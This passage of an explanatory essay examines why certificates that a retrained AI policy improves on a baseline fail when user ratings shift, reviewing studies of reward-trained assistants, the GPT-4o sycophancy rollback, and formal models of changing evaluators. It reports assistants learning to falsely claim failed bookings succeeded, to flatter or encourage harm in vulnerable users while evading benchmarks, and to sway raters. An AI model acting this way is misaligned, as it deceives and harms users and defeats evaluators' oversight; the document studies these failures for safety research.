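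The percentages in the table are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces a misleading model, but better evidence that one can exist, since people did approve its wrong answers. An improvement certificate does not depend on how the company obtained its candidate. If the measured reward is approval, a method that selects for it will tend to choose any candidate that is unusually good at getting approval, and the certificate will be true.

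### Targeting a small group of users

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators to find the right answer. Members of the public who give a company thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may want something else, such as encouragement. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Micah Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues, and the LessWrong version of that critique stresses that feedback from users differs in important ways from that of paid annotators.

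In most of the experiments, one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, acted as the assistant and another as the user. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the assistant, and then collected new conversations.

The assistant was almost entirely well behaved at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the simulated users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about errors. Williams and colleagues found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

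In these runs, every user was set up to reward bad behaviour. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also trained the assistant on mixed populations in which only vulnerable users rewarded harmful encouragement. A short description of each user contained a clue to whether they were vulnerable, such as that they were easily convinced or made decisions independently. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

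Williams and colleagues also tested variations in which half the users were vulnerable. In one, the assistant learned to use a clue unrelated to gullibility, which was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another, all users had the same descriptions and opening messages, so the assistant could only learn about a user from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

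A group this small has little effect on an average-score certificate. On a scale from 0 to 1, 2% of users can't change the average by more than 0.02. Suppose a candidate treats 98% of users exactly as the baseline does, but flatters the other 2% until their average rating rises from 0.525 to 0.925. The overall average then rises by 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. With 20,000 ratings, the company's margins of error were about 0.009 and 0.012, so it could not reliably distinguish this change from chance.

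The certificate would also miss the group if its members objected. If 2% of users rated every answer from the all-B policy 0 and the other 98% gave an average rating of 0.55, the overall average would be 0.539, still 0.014 above the baseline.

A separate certificate for the vulnerable users would not solve the problem, mainly because their ratings go up when the model harms them. With enough data, the candidate that harmed them most would pass most easily. The company would also have to know who these users were, and they would supply only 400 of the 20,000 ratings, which makes the margin about seven times wider.

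Standard benchmarks missed the harm for a similar reason. Williams and colleagues tested their models for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the training users had been vulnerable, the differences between the harmful models and the original disappeared, because the test prompts did not contain the clues that triggered the behaviour.

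Filtering the training data helped in some settings but not in others. In the booking task, Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove conversations it judged harmful. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. Adding a second, fixed judge changed which behaviour earned the reward, but the reward was still incorrect.

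The assistant influenced its users, but the reward-generating process stayed the same throughout the experiments, because the same simulator, with the same instructions, rated every round of conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users, such as changes in their values. As in the results of Wen and colleagues, unchanged raters rewarded worse behaviour.

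One of their settings, in which users asked whether to try something risky such as gambling, comes closer to a changed rater. Users who went ahead had a good experience that could raise their later ratings in the same conversation, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would go ahead. But a fixed rule still governs how the advice changes the user's situation and how that situation changes the ratings, so a certificate for whole conversations could account for both changes if the baseline's log contained enough similar conversations.

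Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their setup is unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that reliably lead to higher ratings. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. The experiments show what a training method can learn from users like the simulated ones, but not how common such users are.

### Lowering the bar for everyone

A real assistant often can't tell what a user privately wants. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this case by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. They used an existing training environment designed to make models more empathetic. In it, 24.6% of the users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the researchers varied this share from 0 to 50%.

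Zhang and colleagues then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The researchers counted how often a model *endorsed* a poster, meaning it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault on their part.

The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without any validation-seeking users left this almost unchanged, at 34–36%. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by about three or four percentage points for each ten-point increase in the share of such users, depending on which of two other models judged the replies. Endorsement of posters who were not at fault also rose.

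Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate how well the model distinguished the two groups from how readily it endorsed posters overall. Its ability to distinguish them did not decline, but it endorsed both groups more readily. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Among at-fault posters, endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no such request.

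When the users' goals were visible during training, the model behaved much more like the assistants in the 2024 experiments. It endorsed at least 96% of the people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with other posters who were at fault. Whether a policy targets some users or becomes more lenient with all of them may therefore depend on the information it has about them.

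The effect persisted when Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' scores with scores from a separate model, which rated each whole conversation without seeing the user's hidden goal or emotional score. According to one of the judges, the difference in endorsement between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none fell only from 17.4 to 13.1 points. The separate model could still read the user's reactions in the conversation, and probably gave higher ratings when the user seemed pleased. A company that replaces users' ratings with a neutral reader's may therefore still be rewarding what the users wanted.

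Zhang and colleagues also examined models that other developers had released after similar training. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their original versions did. This comparison is weaker than the controlled experiment because the models also differed in training data and methods. The researchers had predicted beforehand that two particular models would show the effect, but only one did.

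A fixed model again simulated the users in this study, so the results are also evidence about raters who don't change. But they suggest how a changed audience could make the problem worse. Suppose a lenient assistant attracts people who want validation, and the company trains the next version on their reactions. If such people rose from 25% to 35% of users, the measured slope would imply three or four more endorsements per hundred at-fault users. Zhang and colleagues set these percentages themselves, so the study provides no evidence that a lenient assistant would change the mix of real users in this way.

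### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the sycophancy and began restoring the previous version the next day.

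OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without real users, "generally looked good". In a small A/B test, some users received the new model and others the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it seemed to show that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

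An A/B test is stronger evidence than an improvement certificate in one respect, because real people use the candidate policy and respond to it. However, the GPT-4o update still passed its A/B test.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable replies. Safety certificates for the separate changes would likewise not cover the policy that results from combining them, even if the reward were perfectly stable.

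The account fits more than one explanation. Users may have liked flattering replies all along, while OpenAI objected because the replies departed from its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In that case, the raters did not change, but they rewarded worse answers. OpenAI's remarks about user feedback favour this explanation.

Users may also have enjoyed the new model at first and then tired of it, as the two-style assistant's raters tired of style B. OpenAI's first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, offers some support for this, since the company says there that it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. If users did tire of the model, a short A/B test would have measured the certified gain before most of the response term appeared.

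Third, some users may have begun to expect flattery and to rate more candid answers lower. The update was fully live for only a few days, which left little time for such a change, and neither post mentions one.

OpenAI could have compared these explanations by tracking the same users' ratings from day to day, or by asking people who had kept the old model to rate the new model's replies. Its posts include no such figures. They also don't give the size of the A/B test's result, how long the test lasted or whether thumbs-up became less common after the full release. OpenAI says that by 27 April user feedback and other early signals had made the problem clear, but this might mean falling scores or written complaints. The people who complain in writing may not be the people who click thumbs-up.

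In the first post, OpenAI also announces that it will give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should reduce replies that please people at first but annoy them later. But training for long-term results also creates an incentive to make people easier to satisfy, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues warned about recommender systems.

### Whether people's judgement moves

None of these studies shows people scoring the same answer differently after using a particular model, which would be direct evidence of a changed rater. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged a mixture of outputs from both versions and saw each question only once. The simulated users in the other two experiments followed fixed rules, and OpenAI published no such comparison. Together, these sources give good reason to worry about raters rewarding worse answers while their standards stay fixed, but very little evidence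 that an assistant changes those standards.

There is some evidence that users change their behavior in response to the model. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who, after noticing what they saw as sycophantic manipulation, stopped having conversations with the system and used it only for practical tasks. These self-reports do not establish how common this is or how it affects ratings. If many dissatisfied users withdrew, the average rating could rise without anyone changing their standards, as when the professionals left the two-style assistant.

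Longer studies with real users could provide better evidence. A 2025 thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, links to a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, and to a study of chatbots' psychosocial effects. A randomised trial can show whether using a chatbot affects people's wellbeing. To detect a change in the reward-generating process, it would also have to ask participants to score a fixed set of answers before and after using the chatbot, or compare the scores of people who had used different models.

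Field experiments on social media raise a similar difficulty. Researchers can change how a platform ranks posts for randomly chosen users and then survey their attitudes. If their attitudes differ from those of other users, the ranking has changed them. But the certificate concerns scores, so a company that relies on ratings would still need to know whether the new attitudes alter how people score the same post.

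Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people who rate AI replies may construct a preference on the spot, especially when a question concerns values. Their ratings can then depend on more than the reply itself. The paper draws on decades of research into surveys and decisions, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. People also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing.

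In a test on two datasets of human ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. That would be 0.132 on the two-style assistant's scale, about five times the all-B policy's certified gain. However, the shift came from changing whose ratings counted, not from raters changing their minds.

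Unstable ratings invalidate a certificate only if deploying the candidate policy changes the conditions that influence raters, such as their mood or the wording of the instructions.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) models each judgement as depending on the rater's state, which includes mood and attention. The training data then reflect an average over the states raters were in. If stressful work puts many raters in the same state, collecting more ratings does not remove the resulting bias, and checking whether raters agree with one another will not reveal it.

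The two-style assistant fits this model. Suppose fresh raters give style B an average score of 0.60 and tired raters give it 0.40. If three quarters of the raters are fresh, the overall average is 0.55, as in the baseline's log. If reading only style B leaves half of them tired, the overall average falls to 0.50, even though neither group has changed how it scores.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk attribute changes in raters' states mainly to working conditions, such as distressing material and heavy workloads, rather than to the policy under evaluation. A policy that produced more distressing replies could worsen those conditions. But they present the whole effect as a hypothesis, with five testable predictions and a planned pilot study, and do not claim to have found it in any deployed model.

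## Whose judgement counts when the rater has changed

If deploying a policy changes the raters, the meaning of "at least as good as the baseline" can depend on which raters judge. The company could ask people who are used to the baseline to judge both policies, or people who have been reading only style B, so each policy has two possible scores. By the formulas for the two-style assistant, raters who never see style A give both styles an average of 0.50.

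| | Raters used to the baseline | Raters used to all-B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| All-B policy | 0.550 | 0.500 |

Raters used to the baseline prefer the all-B policy by 0.025, and raters used to all-B are indifferent, so neither group thinks all-B is worse. But the realised gain is −0.025, because it compares the first group's rating of the baseline (top left cell) with the second group's rating of all-B (bottom right cell).

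Certificates rely on the original raters because the log contains only their judgements, but that doesn't show that they are the right judges. Deciding whose judgement should count is harder when the original raters and the changed raters rank the policies in opposite orders.

### A process with several evaluators

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to represent the different evaluators separately. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of *cognitive states* that a person may be in to the usual states and actions. Here θ stands for a cognitive state and no longer for the share of style A. A transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so the system's actions can change the person as well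 as the situation. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues informally define R_θ as the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce for the person in state θ. Such methods don't cleanly separate preferences from tiredness, bias or false beliefs, so the same rater can count as having different reward functions when tired and when rested.

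An ordinary MDP has one expected reward for each step, but in a DR-MDP any of the reward functions can score any step, including steps where the person was in a different cognitive state. The reward function a person has before they change can therefore score a future in which they have changed.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Formally, no policy π maximises the expected sum of R_θ for every reachable θ, meaning every cognitive state that some policy could bring about. An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so it is never ambiguous in this sense.

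### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them puts Bob in the influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. Original Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he were to become a believer, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing.

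The paper gives scores of −100 and +100 for the influencing action. The scores below for doing nothing come from an appendix example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the baseline policy does nothing, the candidate policy influences Bob at every step, and Bob starts in his original state. The first influencing action scores −100 because the original Bob still judges it. Each later one scores +100. Over H steps, the candidate earns −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, and the baseline earns 10H. The candidate is behind after one step (−100 against 10) and after two (0 against 20), but ahead after three (100 against 30).

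The same ten steps have very different totals if another evaluator scores them.

| Who scores the ten steps | Do nothing | Always influence | Is the candidate at least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bob throughout | +100 | −1,000 | No |
| Influenced Bob throughout | −1,000 | +1,000 | Yes |
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 | +800 | Yes |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +1,000 | Yes |

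An improvement certificate for the candidate would thus be true under three of the four evaluators. The fourth, original Bob, rejects it at every horizon, by a margin that grows with the number of steps.

These totals assume that the company knows the payoffs. It could not estimate them from the log of a policy that never influences Bob, because that log doesn't cover the influencing action. Suppose instead that the baseline influences Bob at random on a share p of steps, and an analyst reweights single actions without recording Bob's cognitive state. The log then mixes judgements from influenced and uninfluenced Bob. Influencing actions average 200p − 100, and doing nothing averages 10 − 110p.

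If p is 10%, these averages are −80 and −1, and the always-influence policy fails. If p is 40%, they are −20 and −34, and the same policy passes with enough data. The verdict changes at about 35%. The certificate therefore depends on how much the policy already in use has influenced Bob, because that determines how often each Bob judges.

### Adding up scores from different selves

The measured reward normally comes from whoever the person is at the time. Carroll and colleagues call the sum of these scores *real-time reward*:

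R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise this sum, because each click reflects the user's cognitive state at that moment. An assistant trained on a thumbs-up after each conversation turn would do much the same.

Real-time reward can favour changing a person into someone who gives higher scores. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases with two cognitive states, predictable responses and a change that can't be undone. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than the best it can get without it, every optimal policy will cause the change once the horizon is long enough.

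Influence can raise the measured reward even when the person considers it worse than doing nothing, both before and after they change. In another of their examples, the original person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. The changed person scores more generously, giving the two options 25 and 20. Both prefer doing nothing by 5 points. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 in real-time reward, while constant influence earns 0 + 9 × 20 = 180, more than three times as much.

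The two-style assistant is the reverse case. Whatever share of style A answers raters are used to, they rate B answers at least as highly as A answers, so no group of raters would object to the all-B policy when judging one answer at a time. By the formal definition, there is no normative ambiguity. The average rating still falls after deployment because the policy makes its raters stricter. A comparison by a fixed rater leaves out this change, whichever rater the company chooses.

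A defender of real-time reward could say that if Bob's scores are right, turning him into a believer is best for him over three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that this conclusion needs two contested assumptions: that it makes sense to add up a person's welfare over time, and that the scores of different selves are on the same scale. Multiplying all of original Bob's scores by ten leaves his preferences the same but reverses the result. Doing nothing now adds 100 per step and the first influencing action subtracts 1,000, so constant influence never produces the higher total, however long the horizon.

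The two Bobs cannot settle the scale themselves either. Original Bob could protect himself by reporting a larger loss for longer horizons, but influenced Bob could respond by reporting a larger gain. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that the reported numbers would grow without limit.

### Eight notions of alignment

If the person at each step is an unreliable judge, the designer can choose a different judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose reward function scores each step. The table applies them to Bob, starting from his original state with a horizon of at least three steps.

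| Notion | Who scores each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Influence | Can favour making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Locks in the starting judgement |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on improving people's judgement beyond its natural course |
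| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, with policies that alter the natural course of judgement ruled out | Do nothing | Often leaves little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no planning ahead | Do nothing | Allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One evaluator chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Someone has to justify the choice |
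| ParetoUD | Every evaluator the person could become | Do nothing | May allow only inaction |

They conclude that all eight either risk causing undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Their very small examples prove that each failure can occur but don't show how often it would. They also used their own judgement to label influences as undesirable, and they say that readers may disagree with the labels.

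Final reward is the most permissive notion. It favours influencing Bob even when there is only one step, because Bob judges the influence after it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training from human feedback resembles this objective, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. The comparison depends on several simplifications, such as treating each word of the reply as a step that can shift the annotator's opinion.

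Planning only one step ahead removes the incentive to change Bob for the sake of later reward, but some influence brings reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and damages the user's trust later. A longer horizon would account for that damage, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons in its recommender. But it would also let a system discover slower strategies, such as building a habit. Carroll and colleagues therefore find no horizon that is safe in general.

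ParetoUD is their own proposal and is closest to safe policy improvement. It requires a policy to be *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that

expected return of π under R_θ ≥ expected return of doing nothing under R_θ, for every reachable θ.

It then selects a passing policy that no other passing policy beats for some evaluators without doing worse for others. SPIBB has a similar condition, which compares the candidate with the baseline in every admissible MDP, but those MDPs represent uncertainty about one true process. The reward functions here belong to people the user could actually become, and more data would not reduce their number.

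The rule allows some influence in one example, where Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The rule therefore permits an assistant to encourage either career. For Bob, it permits only inaction, because the two Bobs disagree about everything else.

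Even this cautious rule doesn't protect the average rating. If the company replaces doing nothing with its baseline, the all-B policy passes, because raters score it at least as high as the baseline, whatever mixture they are used to. A person might reasonably object to becoming a bored reader, but the DR-MDP can't directly express that objection because its reward functions score states and actions, not the move from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people evaluate changes in their own preferences.

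### Freezing the evaluator

A company can apply the initial-reward idea by fitting a reward model to ratings it collected before deployment and using that model to score both policies. This *frozen evaluator* isn't subject to fatigue or changing standards. The equality R₁ = R₀, required for the importance weight, is true by construction because the same function scores both policies.

If each question arrives independently, the company hardly needs importance weights any more, because it can run the candidate on logged questions without showing anyone the answers, then score those answers with the model. The certificate still requires that the candidate doesn't change which questions people ask or, in longer conversations, how the user's situation develops. It is also not reliable evidence of past raters' judgement if the model was poor at predicting their ratings of the candidate's replies.

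Freezing the reward model makes the certificate true, but only as a claim about the frozen model's scores, not about live ratings. For the two-style assistant, an accurate frozen model scores the all-B policy at 0.55 both before and after deployment. The company's dashboard would show the promised gain of 0.025 while its raters' average fell to 0.50. A company that cares about satisfied users would have to keep collecting live ratings to notice the drop.

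The case for freezing is strongest when influence would raise the ratings. If reading only style B won the raters over and live ratings rose to 0.60, the frozen score would stay at 0.55. The policy would get no credit for the increase, so training on the frozen score would not encourage it to persuade raters for the sake of higher ratings. Original Bob, as a frozen evaluator, rejects constant influence over any number of steps.

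This protects Bob because he starts in a state that most people would consider sound. But if the system already in use has made him believe conspiracy theories before the company fits its model, the frozen evaluator is influenced Bob, who scores ten steps of conspiracy theories at +1,000 and ten steps of doing nothing at −1,000. A candidate that stops influencing him then can't get a certificate. If he later changes his mind by chance, the best policy under the frozen score is to influence him again.

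Carroll and colleagues use the term *reward lock-in* for cases where a system keeps a person's preferences from changing. They describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages these patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Periodically refitting the reward model may not help, because a person kept in one state will continue to express the preferences of that state.

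Using a frozen evaluator can also lead an assistant to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. An assistant that maximises the score his initial self would give motivates him to become one. As a poet he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. The frozen score stays the same however unhappy he becomes.

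### Teaching and manipulation can look the same

Good teaching changes people's judgement too. Suppose the baseline gives short, confident answers, and a candidate also shows readers how to check them. Raters who are used to the baseline find the checking tedious, and rate the baseline 0.60 and the candidate 0.50. After some weeks with the candidate, they have learned to notice unsupported claims, and they now rate the baseline 0.40 and the candidate 0.65.

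A frozen evaluator rejects this candidate by 0.10. The raters who have learned from it prefer it by 0.25, and the company's recorded average would rise from 0.60 to 0.65. Rejecting the candidate seems wrong, since its users have become better judges. But a different candidate could produce the same four numbers by flattering its readers until they expected praise in every answer, and the frozen evaluator would be right to reject that one.

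Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example in their appendix. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has energy. The states, actions, transitions and rewards are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of influencing Bob. If they are right about both, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can be correct in both cases. Even nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since she might have good reasons for wanting to rest.

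One objection is that the model is incomplete, since any difference between Diana's case and Bob's should appear in the states or the rewards. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is incomplete but doubt that anyone could elicit every morally relevant detail in practice. Their argument therefore limits what a company can conclude from scores, but it doesn't rule out that people can tell teaching from manipulation when they know how the change happened.

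A user's later approval is a poor test of whether an assistant served them well. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that it can satisfy her more by soothing her health worries than by encouraging better habits. Alice ends up truly content, although her earlier self would have been horrified. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing human-like AI, explains how such approval can arise without any false statement. A system can frame options, order them or repeat them warmly until one feels like the user's own choice, and because this doesn't seem coercive, the user doesn't guard against it. *Situating Vulnerability* concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy and that disclosure alone can't solve the problem. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) similarly concludes that users of social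 robots, however well informed, have not consented if the decision was never really theirs.

These arguments count against letting the changed rater decide, but they don't always support the original rater. For example, a student's earlier self is a poor judge of what the student has learned.

### Proposals to judge the change itself

Some recent work focuses on how preferences form rather than on satisfying them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI systems should aim to match those preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose treating alignment as controlling how a system influences people's preferences over time. They want changes in values to be coherent, based on sound information, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person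 on reflection. They also want these changes to leave people more capable under uncertainty.

Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions already shape preferences deliberately and that many people accept this. Schools try to develop fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to reduce the desire to smoke. Medical ethics distinguishes autonomous preferences from those that result from coercion or illness. These examples weaken the case for forbidding all influence, which is what constrained real-time reward does. But requiring approval on reflection again raises the question of which self does the reflecting, since influenced Bob might reflect at length and still want his conspiracy theories.

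Kanwal and Tran also challenge the idea of a neutral starting point. They review evidence that people form preferences through experience and the tools they use. The assistant's original raters had already spent months reading answers, one in four of which was an A answer. Freezing their judgement would preserve whatever influence the baseline has had on it.

Their distinction between layers of preference suggests a more practical problem with ratings. People have immediate wants, goals, long-term commitments and broader values, and these can conflict. A thumbs-up given seconds after reading an answer probably reflects immediate wants more than the others. If Alice enjoys being told not to worry, her rating can rise while her commitment to eating well stays the same. Both a live rating and a frozen one would miss that commitment unless the company also asked about her longer-term aims.

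Personalisation makes the choice of evaluator more pressing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning what each user wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves a user's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes. A certificate based on the changed rater's judgement would count laundering as an improvement. A frozen evaluator would give no credit for the shift, but it would also ignore a user who had changed their mind for good reasons.

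The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence, so companies have no agreed standard to adopt. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, says each organisation should define its own criteria for the context and monitor interactions against them. It also recommends logging outputs where manipulation may arise, reviewing them in sensitive settings and collecting complaints from users. These records could help a reviewer see whether the assistant changed people's minds with evidence or with flattery, which the reviewer can't tell from the ratings alone.

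A company that writes its own criteria should do so before it scores a candidate. Three of the four evaluators in Bob's ten-step comparison would approve of turning him into a conspiracy theorist, so a company that chose its evaluator afterwards could easily find one that agreed.

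## Whether treating the rater as part of the environment restores the guarantee

The DR-MDP includes a person's changing judgement in the decision process and gives a fixed rule for how each action affects it. This suggests an objection to much of the argument so far. A rater who tires of style B is reacting to answers they have read. If the state includes those answers, the rule that turns a state and an action into a rating is the same under every policy. The assistant and its raters then form one larger Markov decision process, to which the old theorems apply. On this view, the company's only mistake was to use a state that contained just the question.

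The objection is formally correct when the rater's response depends only on recorded history. If h is everything the rater has read so far, the probability of a rating becomes R(r | s, h, a), which doesn't depend on the policy, so the reward terms cancel again. *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same construction, turning a process with memory into a Markov one by including the whole history in the state.

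*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) also grants that a series of changing decision problems is equivalent to one long episode in a "mega" process with fixed rules. In its example, a robot does a daily task by walking, which earns 8 points, or by running, which earns 10. Running wears out the motors, which slightly lowers later rewards for both walking and running. An analyst who treats the wear as an outside change will recommend running every day, while one who includes it in the state can discover that walking is better in the long run.

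Enlarging the state also weakens the two-worlds argument. If raters respond to what they have personally read, their ratings will show this when B happens to occur several times in a row, provided the log contains enough such runs. However, predicting how ratings will change does not settle whose ratings should count.

### Recorded and hidden conditions

Suppose that before every answer, the company records whether the rater is fresh or tired. As in the earlier example, fresh raters give style B an average of 0.60 and tired raters give it 0.40. After a B answer, fresh raters become tired 10% of the time and tired raters recover 10% of the time. After an A answer, fresh raters stay fresh and tired raters recover 60% of the time.

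At these rates, a quarter of the raters are tired at any moment under the baseline. The log of 20,000 ratings contains about 11,250 ratings of B by fresh raters and 3,750 by tired ones, and it records every change in a rater's condition. From these, an analyst can calculate that half the raters would be tired under the all-B policy and that its average rating would settle at 0.50. The company can therefore learn that the candidate is worse than the baseline without running it.

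*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) uses weights that suit this case. Each weight is how often the candidate would reach a state and take an action, divided by how often the baseline does. In the long run, a tired rater reads a B answer 50% of the time under the candidate and 18.75% under the baseline, for a weight of 2.67. The weight for a fresh rater is 0.89, and neither weight causes any difficulty.

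If the company doesn't record the raters' condition, it has to weight whole histories. Each B answer multiplies the weight by 4/3, and a single A answer reduces it to zero. In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), Kallus and Uehara proved that the smallest achievable error generally grows exponentially with sequence length if the whole history can matter, but only polynomially if the recorded state contains everything relevant. They showed that the exponential growth can affect a broad class of estimators, not just importance sampling.

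In *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the error still grows exponentially after the history becomes part of the state. The larger process has fixed rules, but it also has an enormous number of states, most of which never appear in the log.

The company could try to infer tiredness from signs such as reading time. Chandak and colleagues warn that past observations are often not enough to infer a hidden variable, even if the process is fixed. A rough measure can also bring back the original error. If the label "tired" covers both slightly and very tired raters, the all-B policy may increase the share of very tired ones, which would lower the average rating for that label.

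### Histories long enough to show the response

Suppose the company logs every answer each person reads but not the person's condition, and divides its 20,000 ratings into separate histories of equal length. The table shows how often the baseline produces only style B in a history.

| Answers in a history | Weight of an all-B history | Histories in the log | Expected number that are all B |
|---|---|---|---|
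| 1 | 1.33 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4,000 | 949 |
| 10 | 17.8 | 2,000 | 113 |
| 20 | 315 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 30 | 5,600 | 667 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.1 trillion | 200 | 0.00000000006 |

If raters remember only the last ten answers, the log contains about 113 ratings that show the full response. By Hoeffding's inequality, their average has a margin of about 0.115 at 5% risk, which is too wide to detect a fall of 0.05. To match the original certificate's margin of 0.0115, the company would need about 11,000 all-B histories, or 2 million ratings, which a large company could collect.

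If boredom takes 100 answers to develop, the company can't practically rely on chance to produce a long enough run of B answers. The probability of 100 B answers in a row is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. If a million people each read 100 answers a day, the company should expect to wait about 8,500 years for one of them to see only B answers in a day.

With the larger state, the method at least fails safely. Every 100-answer history in a realistic log includes style A, so every weight is zero and the candidate's lower bound can't be above zero. The algorithm then returns "No Solution Found" instead of a false certificate. SPIBB would likewise copy the baseline's probabilities after any history that the log lacks. But if the company shortens the history to ten answers to get a usable result, and boredom takes 100 answers to set in, the certificate can be false again.

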